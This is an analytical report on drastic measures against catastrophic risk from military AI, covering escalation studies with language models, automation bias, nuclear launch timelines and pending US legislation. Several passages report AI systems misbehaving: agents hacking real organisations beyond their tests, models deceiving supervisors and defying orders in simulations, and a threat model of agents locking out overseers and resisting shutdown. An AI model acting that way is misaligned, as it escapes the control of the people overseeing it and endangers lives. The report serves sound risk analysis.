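# Drastic measures to reduce catastrophic risk from military AI, and what they would cost

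## What counts as a drastic measure, and the dangers it is aimed at

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once took human perception or judgement. Most of it does routine jobs, such as planning supplies, sorting intelligence or predicting engine failures. Some of it steers vehicles, recommends targets or attacks them. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) traces automation in war back to Second World War torpedoes that homed in on the sound of a ship. Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, has sped up this automation since about 2017. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, describes several countries that already use such software to advise commanders on the battlefield.

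Some researchers, legislators, campaigners and AI company staff fear that military AI could help cause a military catastrophe, and they think ordinary safeguards cannot prevent one. A military catastrophe here means a nuclear war, a war between great powers or a loss of human control over armed force, with millions of deaths or irreversible political effects.

Ordinary safeguards are principles, training and voluntary commitments, which let an armed force go on building more or less what it had planned. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, including that its systems should be traceable and governable. Its Directive 3000.09, the standing US policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for training so that operators understand what a system can and cannot do. Over 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is voluntary and,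 as Garcia points out, carries no penalty for a state that ignores it.

A drastic measure makes a state or company give up a capability, revenue or freedom of action that it has or plans to have, in order to lower the chance of a catastrophe. One example is a treaty that obliges states to scrap a class of weapon. Whether a rule is drastic depends on what it makes states or companies give up, which can't be judged from its wording alone. "Humans must stay in control" requires no sacrifice if every planned system already complies, but a large one if a state has to retire a system that does not. A measure can also require a large sacrifice without reducing the danger.

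### Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and piloted drones

A restriction on military AI, drones or killer robots may not apply to the other two, even though people often use the three terms interchangeably.

A person flying a remotely piloted drone chooses the target and fires, though software may still help a lot. In November 2020, an operator more than 1,000 miles away killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a remotely controlled machine gun. According to Maas and colleagues, AI reportedly corrected the aim for a signal delay of over a second and a half. The operator probably could not have made the shot without that correction, but the gun was not an autonomous weapon, because a human chose whom to shoot and when to fire.

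An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Israel's Harpy, a standard example, circles over an area and dives on radars it detects. Its crew picks the area and launch time but not the particular radar.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. An officer who has a few seconds for each recommendation and no other source of information merely approves it, and the result may differ little from that of an autonomous weapon. Garcia warns that commanders under time pressure might rely on the recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not cover these systems.

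A person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot fire until that person approves the attack, and "on the loop" if the weapon fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The guns that defend warships against incoming missiles can work the second way, because there is little time for approval. Some weapons can work either way. The SGR-A1 sentry gun, which South Korea briefly deployed on its border with North Korea, came with an optional autonomous mode. Nobody can tell from the outside which mode such a gun is in. US policy does not require a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which gives commanders considerable discretion.

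### Four routes to catastrophe

**Escalation between states.** If one country fields software that finds targets and proposes responses faster than its staff officers can, a rival may do the same for fear of falling behind. In a crisis, both governments then have less time to check whether the software has correctly interpreted a radar contact or a troop movement. They also cannot know how their systems will behave against the enemy's, because they cannot test them together beforehand. A misread signal can set off a series of responses that turns a skirmish into a war neither government chose. Garcia describes most of this chain and attributes the unpredictability to how machine-learning systems behave in situations their training data did not cover. She also reports supporters' serious argument that software with a wider view of the battlefield could improve aim and lower casualties. Both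 claims can be true, since a system can be right more often than an officer and still fail in the crisis where an error matters most. Garcia explains how such failures could happen but gives no measured error rate.

**Error or haste in nuclear decisions.** Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Software in an early-warning system could mistake something harmless for incoming missiles, and a leader with minutes to act could authorise a launch before anyone understood the error. AI that works as intended could also make nuclear use more likely. As it gets better at finding an opponent's missiles and submarines, the opponent may begin to doubt that its forces would survive a first strike and prepare to use them sooner. A rule that a human must give the launch order would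 not rule out either scenario, because a human makes the decision in both. Maas and colleagues rate the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as considerably more dangerous than autonomous weapons alone.

**AI systems acting outside their instructions.** In this scenario, an armed force gives an AI agent, a program that takes many steps by itself towards a goal, access to the networks that carry orders or assign weapons. The agent then pursues its goal by unauthorised means, or pursues aims that its makers did not intend but that it acquired in training. It acts faster than its supervisors can read its records, and by the time they notice, it has locked them out or set forces in motion. Unlike a jammed gun, which stops, a capable agent may work around obstacles, possibly including attempts to switch it off. Maas and colleagues note that machine-learning systems already often achieve their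 stated goals in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways. They leave much more advanced AI outside the main scope of their chapter, but warn that its risks could be especially significant if armed forces use it. The limited evidence for this danger comes mainly from tests and from incidents outside combat.

**Seizure of power.** A leader who wants to rule by force has always needed many people to obey. In August 1991 the coup in Moscow collapsed after troops balked at storming the Russian parliament. If machines do the patrolling, surveillance and shooting, a small group that holds the command codes needs far fewer willing people. The same machines can then protect the group from removal, so the harm could be irreversible even if few people die. Actors other than a government could also seize power this way, such as a general or an insider at a supplier who has kept secret access. Maas and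 colleagues mention this danger only briefly, when they list mass internal repression among the uses of autonomous weapons that need more research.

A measure that blocks one of the last two routes can make the other easier. Software that obeys every order would remove the danger of machines acting on their own, but it would also carry out a coup if ordered to. Designing it to refuse some orders might stop a coup, but the designers would then have to trust its judgement about which ones to refuse.

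Swarms of small drones that hunt people down are another possible route to catastrophe, but Maas and colleagues doubt that such attacks could soon reach their threshold for a global catastrophe, which is a million deaths across several regions. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, dramatised these attacks in its *Slaughterbots* films of 2017 and 2021. Maas and colleagues discuss an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the institute, that killing 100,000 people this way would cost $40 million. He assumes that each drone costs $100, that half of them fail, and that delivery doubles the bill. One reason for Maas and colleagues' doubt is limited supply. In 2019 the defence publisher Janes expected the world to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over ten years.

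That reason is much less convincing now. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme set out in December 2025 to buy about 340,000 small drones in two years for $1 billion. These are cheaper and simpler than the machines Janes counted, and many small drones still need a pilot. They also cost nearly $3,000 each, about thirty times Aguirre's price. Maas and colleagues also argue that states wanting to kill on that scale already own weapons that can do it, and this reason holds up better. Swarms seem more likely to make a catastrophe worse, or to help someone seize power, than to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

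### The scale of the build-up

Most states keep their military AI secret, so the US budget is the best public view of how fast the field is growing. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is the Pentagon office that tests uncrewed systems and the software that coordinates them. It replaced Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

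The comparison flatters the growth, however. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, so part of the jump is probably a change of bookkeeping. ExecutiveGov also gives a breakdown of $53.6 billion of the money, under the Drone Dominance name:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
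| Defence against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that coordinate with one another) | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

$55 billion is therefore too high a figure for spending on autonomous weapons. But the budget line for collaborative autonomy alone is about twenty times the group's whole budget for 2026.

The money is also unlikely to arrive. Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular defence budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. That bill was to provide $350 billion for defence, including another $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*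 (2026) reported that by October 2026 the House had approved only a plan for a $60 billion bill, largely for munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate had not acted. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. The law firm Holland & Knight, in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), judged the bill increasingly unlikely to pass before the new Congress sits, although Senate Republicans had just urged its passage. In early December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that reconciliation appeared to have no way forward.

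The regular bills provide far less. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) has $1 billion for the group, and the draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* has an additional $3 billion. By early December Congress had enacted neither, and government funding was due to lapse on 11 December. These sums are worth checking against the outcome of all three bills.

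Even the smaller sums would be several times the group's 2026 budget, and the Pentagon has other ways to continue. Emil Michael, its technology chief, has said that if Congress refuses the money, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for cheap drones. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy has similar aims. A memo published on 3 December set milestones for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* found that support for the command in Congress was uncertain.

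According to The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09, the main US safeguard, "was not designed to contemplate". Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the fighting with Iran, but he did not say that the update would be stricter.

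### Four questions for any measure

Supporters of a drastic measure should be able to name the step towards catastrophe that it would prevent, and to say whether it would make catastrophe more likely by another route. A ban on autonomous weapons, for example, does nothing about a false alarm in an early-warning centre.

*What would be lost, and who would lose it?* A measure may require a state to spend money or give up a military advantage. Sometimes it also leads to deaths that the forgone system would have prevented by hitting its targets more accurately or shooting down more missiles. People may also die because a state fields a useful system late, but if the state waits too long to restrict a dangerous one, its forces may become unable to do without it.

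Verification is how the parties to an agreement confirm that the others are keeping it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a sentry gun is in autonomous mode or which model is running on a military server.

Some drastic measures protect a state even if it adopts them alone. For example, a government that gives its leaders more time to assess an alarm is less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever its rival does. Other measures, such as giving up a weapon that the rival keeps, leave the state exposed. These need either an agreement that both sides can check or a convincing argument that the weapon was not worth having.

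## Checking the evidence that military AI could cause a catastrophe

Once supporters of a drastic measure have named the step towards catastrophe that it would prevent, they need evidence that the step could happen. No military catastrophe involving AI has happened yet, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from simulated crises, experiments on people, accidents with older weapons, tests in which AI agents misbehaved, and the little that armed forces and reporters have made public about recent combat.

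### Language models in simulated crises

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions or choose between options in words. Armed forces have begun trying these models for planning, so researchers have put the models in charge of imaginary countries to see how far they escalate conflicts.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 simulated days. They could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and were told that the consequences would be real. All five models tested, including GPT-4, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, most of them even when the scenario began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto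 and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The models tested are long out of date, and one lacked the safety training that companies give to the models they sell.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used far more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

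In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike or went further. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Actions reached the level of all-out nuclear war three times, but a model deliberately chose that level only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the simulation raised it to the top level, because it randomly made some actions more severe to represent accidents.

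GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons far more often under time pressure, in all of its games with a deadline and 17% of those without one. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. Still, an armed force that tested this model only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

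The rules explain part of these results. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Restraint therefore lost ground by design, and GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against the other two models. The script also encouraged escalation. One leader had a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures, and some games included a warning to the rising power that the opportunity might not come again, so a model that escalated was partly playing its role. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings statistically.

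Nobody seems to have replicated his tournament, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of a related question. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, which develops military decision systems for the US government. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put every question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had to recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

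The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would have included it. A 95% rate would require a chance of about 9% per decision. Payne's rules may explain much of the remaining difference, although the two studies also used mostly different models.

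If such a model is used as an adviser, its inconsistency may matter more than its average aggression. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines, but doctrine doesn't explain why identical runs disagreed.

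Critics can fairly object that these tests don't predict the advice a real commander would get. A staff officer can ask follow-up questions, check the facts and reject the answer. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no option to consult allies, send a private signal or ask for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a small sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. A model inside a military system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may also behave differently from the plain versions researchers test.

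None of the three studies had people play the same scenarios, so they can't show that models are more dangerous than the officers the models would advise. Some of the escalation may even come from the wargame format. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery (2021), who found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use even before modern language models. In one comparison, however, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave both models and national security experts a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and according to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive.

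The simulations are good evidence that current models give inconsistent advice about escalation, and that a model that answers calmly in one setting may not do so in another. We can't infer much from them about how often a real crisis would go wrong, because that depends heavily on whether people follow bad advice.

### Human over-reliance on machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

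Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore pose a greater risk than those who know the least.

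But those percentages measure how often people changed their minds, including when they switched to correct advice, so they don't measure how often the AI misled them. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring the error itself. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Both figures understate how often people switched to wrong advice when they received it, because the total includes trials in which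 the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

This supports the view that training can protect armed forces from automation bias. But the cadets also differed from the public in other ways, and the surveys took place three years apart, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from training. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because they counted about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change.

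Over-reliance could be worse in a real headquarters. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, while an armed force would normally use a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people make more over-reliance errors when a machine is consistently accurate. An armed force may also instruct its staff to accept the machine's recommendations, in which case even a well-trained officer will pass on its mistakes.

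Something like this happened in 2003, when the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, shot down friendly aircraft in two separate accidents and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Standard practice was to leave the system on its automated settings, which made it harder for a person to catch the error.

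People have also made fatal errors by rejecting a machine's output. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Neither the Patriot accidents nor the *Vincennes* shootdown led to a catastrophe, so a fatal error with a weapon is not necessarily a near miss for a much larger war.

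### AI agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training in response. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

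These cases are stronger evidence than a simulated war because the agents broke into somebody else's computers. They also fit the fear that an agent will pursue its goal by means nobody authorised.

These disclosures are still imperfect evidence about military systems. None of the agents controlled a weapon. The OpenAI agents' testers had asked them to hack, but the agents did it in the wrong place. An agent that plans fuel deliveries would not be asked to hack. It might also run on an isolated network and need a person's approval for each important step. No one can calculate a failure rate from the disclosures without knowing how many tests ended normally and how many breaches went unnoticed.

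On the other hand, enemies would try to deceive a military agent, and ordinary tests may not reproduce this. The separation between a military network and the outside world also depends on people setting it up correctly, as the separation in Anthropic's tests did. If that separation failed, secrecy might keep the public from hearing about it.

Fujimoto and Benz summarise an experiment that comes closer to the military case, in which Xu and colleagues (2025) put 12 language models in simulated high-stakes settings. Some models deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This is a worrying kind of disobedience, but a model may act differently when its output controls something real.

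### What is known about AI in the Iran war

The United States used AI-enabled decision-support systems in its 2026 war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to identify possible targets. Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Earlier trials make this speed plausible. Before 2026, 20 people using Maven in a US Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

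Much less is known about how the software affected particular attacks. Anyone who alleges that it picked the wrong building, or that an officer approved a strike without checking, would have to show what the system recommended, what data it used and what the officer did next. Armed forces rarely release records of this. An official who says AI made the strikes more accurate should have to produce the same evidence.

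The war in Gaza shows why early accounts of military AI need checking. The first reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants, said that officers had only seconds to check each target it proposed. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think this was probably wrong. They say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. If so, removing the software would not by itself have removed the danger to civilians, because commanders could have applied the same loose standard to targets found by human analysts.

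The fighting in Iran is also weak evidence about a crisis between great powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after a misjudged strike, and it could not match the speed of American targeting. The war does show that the United States is willing to make these systems central to a large campaign before the public has any measure of their error rate.

### The case that military AI reduces harm

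Opponents of drastic measures point out that people make terrible mistakes in war without AI. The 290 people killed by the *Vincennes* might have lived if its crew had trusted the ship's computer. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they often act on a small part of the available information. Software can process far more of it in the same time. Rivera and colleagues, summarising the arguments for such systems, note that its decisions may also be less emotional.

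The same reasoning applies to larger dangers. A commander who learns within a minute that a suspicious radar contact is an airliner has less reason to fire, and a leader with a more reliable picture of the enemy's movements is less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack. On this view, restricting military AI also causes deaths that nobody will trace to the restriction.

This argument is serious, and anyone who proposes removing a system should have to answer it. But the evidence for it is about as thin as the evidence of danger. It consists of plausible mechanisms and a few cases such as the *Vincennes*, rather than a public comparison of civilian deaths with and without AI. Accuracy per strike is also the wrong measure if the software makes many more strikes possible. If a system halves the share of strikes that hit wrong targets but lets an armed force strike three times as often,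 the number of wrong strikes rises by half. It is unknown whether this happened in Iran.

### How strong the evidence is for each route

The evidence that AI could drive *escalation between states* is moderate. Researchers have found, in separate studies, that language models sometimes give aggressive and inconsistent advice and that people sometimes follow a machine that is wrong. The missing experiment would put real officers through the same crisis with and without a realistic decision-support system, and compare how often they escalated. An armed force could run it for a tiny fraction of the cost of most drastic measures, and both supporters and opponents of these measures should want to see the result.

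The evidence that AI in particular could cause *error or haste in nuclear decisions* is weak. The simulations used models in place of leaders or their advisers and did not test software that watches for incoming missiles. The Patriot accidents are a closer comparison, since an automated system misidentified aircraft and people had little time to correct it, but a nuclear warning centre has different sensors and procedures. The case for acting on this risk rests mainly on how little time leaders would have and how much harm a single mistake would do, and both were true before AI.

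There is strong evidence that AI systems act outside their instructions, since they have done so on real networks. The evidence that this could lead to a military catastrophe is weak, because none of these incidents provided a test of the further steps from a breach of a company's computers to a loss of control over armed force. The evidence therefore justifies strict limits on what AI agents can access more clearly than a halt to all military use.

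The evidence for a *seizure of power* is the weakest, because no experiment or incident reviewed here tests it. The argument that machines, unlike soldiers, might never refuse an order may be reason enough for a simple precaution, such as dividing the command codes among several people. But a state that gave up a whole class of weapons for this reason alone would be making a large sacrifice to avoid a danger that nobody has yet found a way to measure.

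## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and giving leaders more time

Governments can lower the risk of nuclear error by keeping AI out of some part of nuclear command and control, or by changing their forces and war plans so that leaders have longer to decide. Most nuclear powers would give up almost nothing by banning machines from launching nuclear weapons. At the other extreme, if the United States retired its silo-based missiles, it would give up about 400 missiles and a replacement programme it has already begun.

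### How many minutes a leader has

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. It works only if the order goes out early enough for the missiles to leave their silos before the warheads arrive.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and campaigning group, estimates that a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Satellites see the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute. Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, put the warning centre's first assessment at three minutes. In a 2016 presidential debate, Hillary Clinton said that about four minutes pass between the president's order and the launch. These figures give a rough timeline, with 12 minutes assumed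 for the submarine missile:

| Event | Minutes after launch from Russia | Minutes after launch from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 1 | 1 |
| Warning centre gives its first assessment | 4 | 4 |
| Last moment to order a launch on warning | 26 | 8 |
| Warhead lands | 30 | 12 |

The president therefore has at most 22 minutes in one case and four in the other. Aides must use part of that time to reach the president, explain the attack and set out the options. An attacker could also create both cases at once by firing at Washington from a submarine while its land-based missiles were on their way to the silos. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in *From the Shadows* (1996) that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Ronald Reagan complained in *An American Life* (1990) that he would have had six minutes.

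If AI cut the first assessment from three minutes to one, the president would gain two minutes to decide. That is a lot if the president would otherwise have only four minutes, but very little if the president would have 22.

Ending launch on warning would remove the president's deadline for deciding whether to retaliate. The president could wait to see whether any warheads landed, then take hours or days to choose a response with the surviving forces. A false alarm about missiles from Russia would become obvious after about half an hour, when nothing exploded.

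### A human decision for every launch

The mildest measure requires a person to decide on every nuclear launch. It prevents a state from building a system that fires on a false reading with nobody to stop it. The rule alone can't stop an AI agent from breaking into a command network, so the network also needs physical separation and good security.

Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would change little in the United States. The Pentagon already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

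In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president no time to respond, so the United States should consider an AI system that could order retaliation according to plans chosen beforehand. An enemy would then gain nothing by killing the president. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for the same purpose, though by most accounts it left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

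Lowther and McGiffin identify a real weakness, but giving a machine authority to retaliate could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. Submarines at sea, protected communications and a clear line of successors address the same weakness with less risk.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy, would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Today, 2026). The committee's Republican majority took most of its AI text from a bill by two Democrats, and members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023, so the idea has unusually wide support.

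Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* has a slightly different ban, on using AI for the "execution of launching or detonating" a nuclear weapon. The committee's wording covers only the decision, but Slotkin's, read literally, could also cover software that merely carries out a human's order, if that software counts as AI.

The committee's ban was not yet law in early December 2026. The full House had passed its own version of the NDAA by October (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

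Even if Congress enacts the clause, it will not cover the warnings that presidents rely on instead of raw sensor data. Suppose a program in the warning centre mistakes sunlight on high clouds for the engines of 200 missiles. An officer with three minutes to assess the alarm passes on the program's count. Aides show the president the predicted impact sites and the available responses, and the president orders a launch. This would not break the ban, because a human made the decision, even though it was based on the program's mistake.

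The concern that AI could influence launch decisions is realistic because US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how such systems process, verify and present information. AI used in this way would also shape what the president believes.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

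On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise is political, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping it. Like the Senate clause, it covers the decision but not early warning of an attack. France and Britain have a broader policy of human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. That would include early warning, but a state could fulfil the promise by having an officer look at an AI program's output.

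The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command and control as a whole, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI will not by itself start a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding. The UN's voting record shows 118 states in favour, nine against and 44 abstaining. All the nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

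A government can vote against the resolution and still want humans to control its nuclear launches. France, whose own policy is human control, opposed the text when a UN committee first voted on it, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* recorded. The United States also voted no. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links that vote to the reason the United States gave for rejecting a broader resolution on military AI, which was that it risked leading to "a global governance regime". In October 2026, the United States told the same committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

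**Russia** voted against the nuclear resolution in committee. In November 2026 a UN committee approved Russia's own resolution on AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, but it expressly excludes military uses. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, also reports that **China** called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety at the Security Council in September, while the United States rejected global governance. China is not listed among the countries that opposed the nuclear resolution in committee, so it seems to have abstained. Its 2024 statement with the United States is still its clearest commitment on nuclear AI, and the AI dialogue that the two countries agreed to start in 2026 may be a chance to extend it.

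On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control, as Periódico Zócalo reported in *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the conference where the parties made this call.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear targeting

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. Section 6 would bar the Pentagon from using AI to carry out a nuclear launch or select nuclear targets, so planners would have to match weapons to targets without it.

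Keeping AI out of launch decisions would prevent a model from proposing a strike that American planners think is limited but that hits a bunker from which the enemy's leaders command their forces. Those leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to kill them and respond with their entire arsenal. Human planners can make the same mistake, but a model could repeat it in hundreds of strike options before anyone noticed.

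Under Section 6 of the bill, the Pentagon "may not" use AI for these two nuclear purposes, but Section 3 lists them among the "high-consequence" applications that a senior official can approve after testing and legal review. Because the ban is explicit, it should override the approval process, though Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the two uses from Section 3. In Responsible Statecraft, a commentator named González called it misleading to say that the bill would "prohibit" the armed forces' use of AI. That criticism is correct for military AI in general, but the bill does prohibit these two uses.

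The ban also leaves a large gap because it covers selecting targets but not finding them. An AI program could search satellite images for a rival's mobile missiles and give their positions to a planner, who could then select them as targets. The rival would still have reason to fear that its missiles would not survive a first strike. A ban that removed this fear would have to cover the search as well, which would require armed forces to give up much more, because they use the same images and software in conventional war.

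Opponents can argue that even the narrower ban would lead to more deaths if deterrence failed, because a planner who works too slowly may not target a mobile missile before it moves, and that missile may then destroy a city. This is a strong objection for a state that expects to fight a nuclear war and wants to limit the damage, but a state that mainly wants to prevent one has less reason to make its rival fear a disarming strike. Nobody can show that a faster targeting system would save more people in a war than it would endanger by making the war more likely.

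The Senate committee left the targeting ban out of its draft NDAA. The White House was also moving away from such limits. On the day Gillibrand proposed her bill, Donald Trump signed an order calling for AI to be "deployed rapidly" against threats to the United States (Defense One, 2026).

### Keeping AI out of early warning

A ban on AI in early warning would require the warning centres that inform the leader to rely on older software with fixed rules, and on people to judge what the sensors had found. This would prevent a machine-learning system from turning an unfamiliar signal into a confident report of an attack.

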